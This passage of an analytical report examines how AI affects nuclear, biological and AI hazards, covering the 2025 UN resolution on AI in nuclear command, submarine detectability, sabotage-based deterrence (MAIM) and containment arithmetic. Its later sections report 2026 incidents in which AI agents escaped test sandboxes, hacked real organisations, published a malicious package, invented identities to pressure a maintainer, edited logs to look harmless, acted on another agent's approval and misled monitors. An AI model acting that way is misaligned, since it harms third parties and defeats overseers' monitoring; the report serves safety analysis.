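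On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution, which is not legally binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and the other three nuclear states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, calls this pattern unsurprising but argues that the resolution gives states a place to continue the discussion.

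It is less clear why states that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI, but the United States was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general. Britain and France did not vote against that resolution in committee, so their objection was probably specific to nuclear weapons. They may have disliked the nuclear resolution's links to disarmament, or its demand for human control over whole command systems instead of particular decisions.

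States may also want to keep some ambiguity about whether they would automate nuclear retaliation. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because a frightened leader has less chance to call off the retaliation. A government that saw an advantage in this would be reluctant to rule out such systems in detail.

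Progress since the vote looks slow. The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. But the Arms Control Association's guide to the pledges reports no agreed definitions or limits on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to enforce human control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in early 2026. Checking a promise about software would be harder than counting missiles, because a state could change the program after inspectors left.

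States can take some precautions without mutual trust or inspection. A state that keeps AI out of one of its warning channels, or uses unrelated software in each, lowers its risk of a false confirmation whatever its rivals do. It could also require the software to show officers the original sensor data and a record of the software's past errors. Governments have a strong interest in taking these steps on their own, because a false alarm could lead them into a war they did not want.

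## AI, the survival of nuclear forces and attacks on AI projects

A leader who doubts a warning of attack can risk waiting for proof only if enough weapons would survive a real attack to retaliate. The weapons a state expects to survive are its second-strike force, and fear of them is a large part of why no nuclear state has tried to disarm another. AI could make these weapons easier to find or to hide. It could also give a state a new reason to attack a rival, if the state comes to believe that the rival's AI will soon leave it helpless.

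### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

Nuclear weapons let a state that is losing on the battlefield destroy its enemy's cities, provided some of the weapons survive. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates this with North Korea in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet an American invasion would be extremely dangerous.

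States keep nuclear weapons in hardened silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly all of them almost at once. Silos don't move, so the survival of a nuclear force depends mostly on its mobile launchers and submarines.

Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each of four submarines. The chance of finding all four is about six in a million (0.05⁴). If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 50%, the chance of finding all four rises to about 6%. That is 10,000 times as likely, but a 94% chance that at least one submarine survives should still deter almost anyone.

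The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption that each boat's chance of being found is independent of the others', which is doubtful. A new way of processing sonar that finds one submarine will probably find others of the same design. Suppose there is an even chance that a single method determines whether all four boats are found or none are, and that otherwise the chances are independent.

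| Chance of finding each submarine | All four found, if independent | All four found, with an even chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0006% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 28% |

The shared weakness makes the worst outcome 4,000 times as likely in the first row and only 4.5 times as likely in the second. The weakness therefore matters most for a fleet that looks safe, and a navy that assessed each boat separately would miss it. The risk also depends on how many boats are at sea. Britain and France have four missile submarines each, but some are always in port, where they are easy targets. If only one is on patrol, an attacker with a 5% chance of finding it has the same chance of finding the whole force.

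### What AI could expose and what it could hide

Mobile launchers seem more exposed than submarines. Radar satellites can watch land at night and through cloud, and AI can search the images far faster than people. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, warn that AI could make it easier to track these launchers and to guide non-nuclear missiles to them. A state that might lose its nuclear weapons in a conventional war would have a reason to use them early. The danger is uneven because Russia and China have mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France do not.

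A cyber attack could disable nuclear weapons or the communications that control them. Fearon expects damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered. States can also isolate their nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks, although submarines need some way to receive orders.

Missile defence would help an attacker most after a first strike had reduced the number of missiles left to stop. Suppose a state has 200 warheads, a first strike destroys 90% of them, and a shield stops 90% of the rest. On average, two warheads still get through, and the chance that none does is only 12%.

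Shields have also been too expensive, because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could reverse this by making military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s for whichever country leads in AI. In the paper's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000.

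That is a hundredfold fall, however. The tenfold fall Pimpale forecasts would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile, and a few cheap decoys would then make defense more expensive than attack again. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on his evidence. Research and administration account for between 49% and 69% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so eliminating that spending would cut the cost of their products by a factor of two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale thinks it could, because much of a component's price pays for engineering and testing.

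AI can also help the defender. It can design better decoys and plan patrols with no pattern for an enemy to learn. More reliable warning would reduce the chance of missing a real attack, which makes a surprise strike less tempting. Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. If the strike depended on 1,000 separate steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work in only 37% of attempts, and an attacker could not verify the 99.9% figure.

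Some countermeasures create new dangers. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that travels long distances by itself, partly because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect defences might smuggle nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance. This would restore deterrence, but the state could hardly guard the bombs there.

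### Will the oceans become transparent?

Analysts disagree most about submarines. *Transparent Oceans*, an Australian National University study that looked ahead to the 2050s, warned in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". In September 2025, City St George's, University of London, published a forecast that AI, drone ships and new sensors could make the oceans far more transparent as early as the 2030s. In Pimpale's version, from June 2026, radar satellites spot the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites find stationary ones, and underwater drones then follow each boat.

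*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) is the strongest evidence on the other side. It examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. The only combination that improved detection was AI with passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

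The two sides are partly answering different questions. Sanchez asks whether the sensors can find a submarine, while Pimpale mostly asks whether a rich country could afford enough sensors. If satellites can't reliably detect submarines, making the satellites ten times cheaper won't help much. Pimpale concedes that the wakes are visible only in certain conditions, that the lasers need clear weather, and that underwater drones can't yet operate well enough alone.

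Sanchez therefore has the better argument about current technology. His forecast is less certain over decades, because AI may speed up research, and some writers expect a century of technological progress within ten years. Faster research can't change how sound and light travel through seawater, but it could reveal a detection method that nobody has yet assessed.

Governments are acting before the argument is settled. In *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese plan for five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. The plan shows that China thinks the goal is worth paying for, but it is weaker evidence that the network will work.

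### Danger from vulnerability that isn't real

A government that wrongly believes its nuclear weapons are vulnerable to attack may behave as dangerously as one whose weapons really are vulnerable. It could keep more missiles ready for immediate launch, or plan to fire on warning of an attack instead of waiting for an explosion.

In the last section's example, the older warning system created a hazard of about 0.09% a year if leaders launched after 1% of its false alarms. If leaders then read that AI had made submarines easy to find, and became willing to launch after 5% of false alarms, the hazard would rise to about 0.44% a year, even if submarines were actually no easier to find than before.

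In a crisis, each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Suppose a leader rates the harm from a war at 100 if the enemy strikes first and 90 if their own side does. Striking first makes sense only if the leader is more than 90% sure that the enemy is about to attack. If the leader believes AI has reduced the harm from striking first to 50, that threshold falls to 50%. The enemy can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other.

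The Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how bias in judging that risk contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise. It also explains why a state that fears losing its leaders and communications might automate retaliation, as the Soviets partly did with the Dead Hand system. Automated retaliation makes a surprise attack less attractive, but an error in the system could start a war.

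Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed, because few political goals would justify the risk. He worries more about mutual fear in a crisis. Attacks on nuclear facilities also do not always lead to nuclear retaliation. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, and Pakistan did not respond with a nuclear strike. But one case is weak evidence, particularly about how a country would respond if it believed it was about to lose its whole arsenal.

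### Attacking a rival's AI instead of its missiles

A state that fears what its rival's AI will do in five years might prefer to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres now, or threaten to. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that this incentive undermines the usual case for racing to build superintelligence. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, every rival that wants to survive has a motive to stop the leader before it builds superintelligence.

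*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) describes three risks for a country that joins an AI race. The country could lose, provoke a war that turns nuclear, or win and then lose control of what it built. Under this report's definitions, the second risk is part of the nuclear hazard and the third is part of the AI hazard, so racing could raise both hazards at once. The risk of losing is mainly a reason governments might accept the other two.

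Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why a state might not launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not stop the programme. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, also both have nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash, in the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are among those who think such an attack relatively unlikely. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

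### When a coming shift in power makes war rational

War is destructive, so two rational governments should normally prefer a deal that reflects what each would gain by fighting. A coming shift in power can prevent that deal, because the state about to become stronger cannot commit to honouring it.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 in total, of which 10 will come before one state's new AI is ready and 90 afterwards. The other state has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 10% chance once the AI is ready. A war reduces each side's payoff by 20.

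Fighting now is worth 30 to the threatened state (half of 100, minus the 20 it would lose by fighting). If it waits, its rival might concede all of the first 10. After that, the threatened state would expect to gain only 9 from a war and lose 20 by fighting it, so its threats to fight would not be credible and it could get nothing more. Waiting is therefore worth 10, and war looks better.

This leaves both sides worse off. The stronger state also expects only 30 from a war today, so it would gain by guaranteeing its rival 40 and keeping 60. But it would struggle to make that guarantee, because nothing forces it to hand over the 40 once the AI works.

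The conclusion depends heavily on two of the assumptions. First, the losses from war have to be small compared with the value of the stake. In this example, fighting stops being worthwhile once the losses reach 40, and the losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost any disputed territory. For war to seem worthwhile, a government would have to believe that it would stay conventional, or that the rival's AI threatened the government's existence anyway. Second, the AI has to be likely enough to transform the balance. If war would bring losses of 20, the threatened state should wait unless it thinks the chance of this is above 20%.

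This may be why estimates differ so much. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close and would make nuclear weapons useless sees a strong motive for war. Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive, sees little reason for panic or preventive attack. If he is right and governments understand this, the threatened state's bargaining position never collapses. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That doubt would also weaken the motive for war.

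Attacks on AI facilities could add a little or a lot to the nuclear hazard. If there is a 5% chance over ten years that one nuclear power uses military force against another's AI facilities, and a 5% chance that such an attack leads to nuclear war, the extra hazard is about 0.025% a year. That would raise a nuclear hazard of 0.4% a year by about 6%. If the chances are instead 30% and 20%, the extra hazard is about 0.6% a year, which makes the total two and a half times as high. There is no record of past attacks to show which pair of guesses is closer.

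### Deterrence by sabotage

In early 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using this motive to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy*, their paper, calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would make clear that it will disrupt any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence. It would start with covert sabotage and cyber attacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. This threat would deter each power from trying to dominate the others. States would agree on the steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid panic.

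The proposed deterrence is aimed mainly at a fully automated loop in which AI systems develop their own successors. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that most laboratories are poorly protected against spies.

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyber attacks on Iran's, and American cyber attacks on North Korea's. Neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so their cases are weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to sabotage.

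Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that MAIM's threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence does, partly because a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection is misplaced, because MAIM works by stopping the project in advance rather than by punishing anyone.

That answer strengthens another objection, from three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who observed that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage works 80% of the time, a state that carries on still has a 20% chance of success, while one that stops has none. The threat deters only if it adds some further harm, such as wasted money or the danger of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but say that repeated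 disruption would still slow it down and reveal its intentions. MAIM would then be a long campaign of sabotage between nuclear powers, with some chance of escalation each time.

Researchers also disagree about timing. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis worries that an automated loop might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to draw the line much earlier, at activities that look more like ordinary research.

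The plan also depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if developers learn to resist cyber attack and other sabotage, missile strikes will be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But poor security also makes models easier to steal. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the Perry World House volume for a shared minimum standard of security at the leading laboratories, so that terrorists and smaller states cannot steal the most capable models. Leaving data centres open to sabotage could therefore raise the biological hazard.

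MAIM's defenders are right that its critics often blame it for dangers that any race would create. Secret projects and sudden breakthroughs would frighten rivals with or without MAIM. Agreed signals and less secrecy would probably help whatever else states do. The claim that threats of sabotage would reliably hold the race back is less convincing, and such threats would make each side quicker to interpret an accident as an attack.

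### Agreements that would remove the motive

The bargaining example shows that, to work, an agreement has to change what the threatened state expects to happen if it waits. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully does not do this, because the weaker state would have to trust the stronger one just when the stronger one could safely break its promise.

Limiting the shift in power can remove the threatened state's reason to fight. In the example, this happens if its later chance of winning a war stays above about 44%, instead of falling to 10%. Delaying the AI can do the same. If the AI arrived only after 30 of the 100 had been shared out, and the threatened state received all 30, waiting would be as good for it as war. Slower development can therefore lower the nuclear hazard even if the AI eventually arrives.

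Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign a treaty that benefits only the laggard. But the example suggests that the leader would gain too if the alternative is a war it might lose. That gives the leader a reason to sign only as long as it takes the danger of war seriously.

Either kind of limit needs verification. Brundage proposes tracking the use of large stocks of advanced chips, so that inspectors would notice if a lot of computing power went missing. But past arms-control agreements took years to negotiate and verify, and he expects the balance in AI to change within weeks or months.

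States can take some steps without a treaty, such as making their submarines and launchers harder to find, so that falling behind in AI does not mean losing the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the same idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and recommend that the United States become resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience weakens the motive for attack on both sides, because a country that expects to survive falling behind has less reason to bomb the country that is ahead.

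Rendall and colleagues suggest that rivals should also share methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal.

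## Whether AI can hold down the hazard from other AI systems

Methods for keeping AI under control would be worth sharing widely because every AI system and operator contributes to the total hazard, whether through misuse or through systems that act against their operators' wishes. Deploying more AI adds sources of danger, but it may also add protection, since AI can monitor other AI systems and find software vulnerabilities before attackers do.

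AI defences against other AI systems lower the total risk only if someone would deploy dangerous AI anyway. A world without advanced AI would have no AI hazard, so in the test for total risk, these defences can reduce λ_AI but never make it negative.

### Incidents and containment

Suppose incidents that would cause a catastrophe if not contained arise at a rate of r a year, and people or software contain each one with probability c. The hazard, excluding one-off risks, is then r(1 − c). If r is 1% a year and c is 90%, the hazard is 0.1% a year. If wider deployment doubles r, c has to rise above 95% for the hazard to fall below 0.1%.

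| Containment before | Needed to break even if r doubles | Needed if r rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

To contain an incident, a monitor has to cover the system and detect the incident, and someone has to act in time. If each of these three steps succeeds 98% of the time, c is only about 94%.

An average value of c can also obscure where most escapes come from. Suppose companies that run their own models have 90 incidents and contain 99% of them, while people running downloaded models have 10 and contain half. On average, 0.9 incidents escape from the first group and 5 from the second. Downloaded models therefore account for a tenth of the incidents but about 85% of the escapes, and perfect containment at the companies would prevent only the other 15%.

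### Agents that left their test environments

The best evidence on both quantities comes from a series of accidents that came to light in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that pooled their discoveries, although each was supposed to work alone. They were looking for answers to test problems, and 93% of the problems they discussed were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

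OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI began shutting the tests down on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet.

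The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. A configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while working on fictional exercises. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security software removed it about an hour later. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

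A fourth incident, from January, emerged only in August, because the first search had missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a similar accident in which OpenAI's models, mistakenly given internet access, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

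Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in a hacking exercise run with the developers' filters switched off. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

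These are the closest we have to measurements of r, and they differ by a factor of about 2,000. Agents misbehaved in 8% of AISI's runs and in about one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's first search. Much of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI also gave every agent internet access, which many of Anthropic's runs may never have had.

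Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because the testers had told the models to attack something and removed the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its public products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. The harm was also tiny compared with a catastrophe, and nobody has measured how often such an incident would grow into one.

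Better training can also lower r. When Anthropic recreated this kind of faulty test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A company would cancel that improvement by putting 2.7 times as many agents in such situations.

### Attackers who use AI

Misuse is harder to count because attackers hide what they do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned others too, and as with the biology cases, nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed.

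The September report that described the biology cases also covers a hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever security products recognised it. Learning to recognise an attacker's tools gives defenders much less time than it used to.

In a criminal case, thieves used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another, attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A security team that takes a day to respond cannot contain an attack that fast, so c can fall even if defenders are as good as before.

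Anthropic disrupted all of these operations, though often after the theft. It found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. That could mean the safeguards work, or that attackers on those models are better at staying hidden.

### How reliable are AI monitors?

People can't review everything that AI agents do. In Anthropic's largest search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged. One person would need about 77 working years to read them at a minute each.

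Both companies have since tested their monitors on records of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Its other safeguards had mixed results on the three incidents it studied in depth:

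| Safeguard | Incidents caught |
|---|---|
| Filters against cyber misuse in Claude Fable 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Filters against dangerous actions by coding agents | 2 of 3 |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | 2 of 3 |

The failure in the last row is the most worrying. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor classed its actions as harmless because of that reasoning. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they reported that the models had believed their targets were simulated. They later withdrew the claim, partly because Mythos 5 usually continued its attack even when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

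These tests are weak evidence of the true value of c. The companies already knew what had happened, and OpenAI used that hindsight to improve its monitors. Even without hindsight, a monitor that catches three incidents out of three can be said with 95% confidence only to have a true success rate above about 37%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 95%, it would have to catch 59 in a row.

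The incidents may also have been unusually easy to catch. Anthropic saw no attempt to conceal evidence in its four cases, although an agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. A system that set out to deceive its monitors from the start could be much harder to catch.

Still, in most of these cases the main problem was that no suitable monitor was running. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Rules like these could raise c a great deal even if the monitors don't improve.

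### More flaws found than fixed

AI can also protect against attack by finding software flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects early access to its Mythos models for this purpose. Anthropic reports that a release from one partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

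Open-source software is improving more slowly. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629. Anthropic says human review limits the pace of reporting.

Even the number of fixes is uncertain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's more detailed ledger. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* found a similar mismatch two months earlier.

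| | Possible flaws found | Fixed, according to the dashboard | Fixed, according to the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |
| Increase | 11,813 | 208 | 15 |

Even the dashboard's figures show only about 100 fixes a month. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still open, even if no new reports arrived.

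The true position is probably better than these counts indicate. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that they leave out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Many of the reported flaws may also be minor. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high in severity, while maintainers rating the same flaws put only 51.3% in those categories.

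AI could also write the fixes, but it has been less reliable at this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. Both models are now out of date, so newer ones may already write better fixes.

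### The time before anyone can download an equal model

Finding a flaw doesn't make it more dangerous as long as only defenders know about it. The danger rises when attackers get a model that can find it too, which will happen at the latest when an open-weight model is as capable as the one the defenders used.

The delay may be short. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities behind the Hugging Face break-in "soon". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that Chinese developers can get within a few months of the American frontier by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both companies sell closed models that compete with open ones, and neither statement is a measurement. But the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, also suggests a short delay. It was approaching the performance of the best American models, according to Axios'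 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), about three months after Glasswing began.

The number of flaws defenders fix in time is roughly the delay multiplied by the rate of fixing. At the dashboard's rate, they would fix about 600 in a six-month delay. Doubling the rate would help as much as doubling the delay, and may be easier, since a developer can pay for more reviewers and engineers but has little control over when a rival releases its model.

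People disagree about whether open release would help defenders. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology. The Glasswing figures lend his view some support, because open-source defenders already have more reports than they can handle. Another tool for finding flaws would help them less than it would help an attacker, who needs only one unfixed flaw. An open model that wrote reliable patches would change this balance.

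### Can trusted systems stay ahead?

One hopeful view is that developers can deploy trustworthy AI first and use it to protect the world from later, worse systems. Glasswing, an early attempt at this, has shown that a lead lets some large companies repair their software sooner but does little for organisations that can't act on it.

The plan also needs trustworthy AI. Mythos 5, from the same model family that Glasswing relies on, was the most likely of the models Anthropic tested to attack systems outside its task. This matters less while people check the AI's bug reports, but it would matter much more if defenders let such a system block attacks or change software without approval. They may have to do that to keep up with attacks that take only hours.

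Sceptics worry that defenders will share the attackers' weaknesses because their models are so alike. Two monitors that each miss 10% of incidents together miss only 1% if their failures are independent. If the second misses half of what the first misses, they together miss 5%. Adding the second monitor would then raise c from 90% to 95%, just enough to offset a doubling of r.

Some evidence supports this worry. One AI model's reasoning misled another model that was monitoring it. Anthropic says it found no further serious incidents, but that finding depends partly on Claude's judgement of other Claude models. At OpenAI, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised but took it anyway after another agent posted its approval.

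But models of the same kind do not always fail together. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when researchers showed them those signs without the earlier context. Some of the shared weakness therefore seems to come from reading the same misleading account. Developers can reduce it by having some monitors judge actions without seeing the model's explanation.

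Competition could reduce the margin even if the technology works, because haste can raise r and lower c at the same time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. During a freeze of about a month, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations.

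Companies do sometimes slow down. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and OpenAI still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. But OpenAI's pause came after its models had broken into another company, and a developer that pauses bears the full burden of the delay while others receive much of the benefit. Anthropic says this is why it wants a verifiable industry-wide agreement on pace. Without one, AI monitoring will probably reduce the hazard from the most careful developers, while the total hazard depends increasingly on the least careful ones and on people who run downloaded models with no monitoring.

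## Shared causes and knock-on effects among the three hazards

The rivalry that makes AI developers hurry can also bring their governments closer to war, and a war between great powers would raise both the nuclear and biological hazards. The hazards can also affect one another directly. Survivors of a nuclear war would struggle to contain an epidemic, and an AI system that escaped human control might kill people with a pathogen or nuclear weapons. The earlier examples left out these links by giving each hazard its own value and stopping at the first catastrophe.

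### How war raises several hazards at once

Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without necessarily being one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, give the usual example of a great-power war, which could push countries to use weapons of mass destruction or to develop new ones. They argue that an AI arms race, even with the AI of 2022, could discourage cooperation and safety precautions and make armed conflict more likely. They deliberately leave out AI's benefits, so their argument describes a way AI could increase the hazards but can't establish its net effect.

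Suppose the chance of a great-power war is 2% a year. In a war year the nuclear hazard is 10% and the biological hazard is 2%, and in any other year each is 0.1%. The average nuclear hazard is then 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.30% a year. The table shows how the average nuclear and biological hazards change if AI doubles the chance of war.

| | War has a 2% yearly chance | War has a 4% yearly chance | Hazard multiplier |
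|---|---|---|---|
| Average nuclear hazard | 0.30% | 0.50% | 1.7 |
| Average biological hazard | 0.14% | 0.18% | 1.3 |

AI might raise the risks of both nuclear and biological catastrophe even if nobody builds a better bomb or a deadlier virus. For example, one power might be tempted to attack another's AI projects.

A small increase in the chance of war can also cancel an improvement elsewhere. Suppose better warning software halves the nuclear hazard in peaceful years, to 0.05%, but the arms race that produced the software raises the chance of war from 2% to 2.5%. The average nuclear hazard stays at 0.30%, and the biological hazard rises slightly, to 0.15%. An evaluation of the software in peacetime would detect the halved nuclear hazard but not the increased chance of war.

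War could raise or lower the AI hazard. Governments might skip safety tests to deploy AI systems sooner, or the fighting might destroy the chip factories that advanced AI depends on.

A common cause also makes catastrophes more likely to happen together. In the example with a 2% annual chance of war, two thirds of the nuclear hazard comes from years with a war. If war is the only link between the two hazards, the chance of a nuclear and a biological catastrophe in the same year is about 0.004%, ten times the result of multiplying their average annual chances.

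Records of first catastrophes can't show how strongly two hazards depend on each other, but knowing their common cause helps. Historians can count great-power wars, so there can be some evidence for an estimate like the 2%. There is almost none for the 10%, because nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a full-scale war against each other.

### When one catastrophe leads to another

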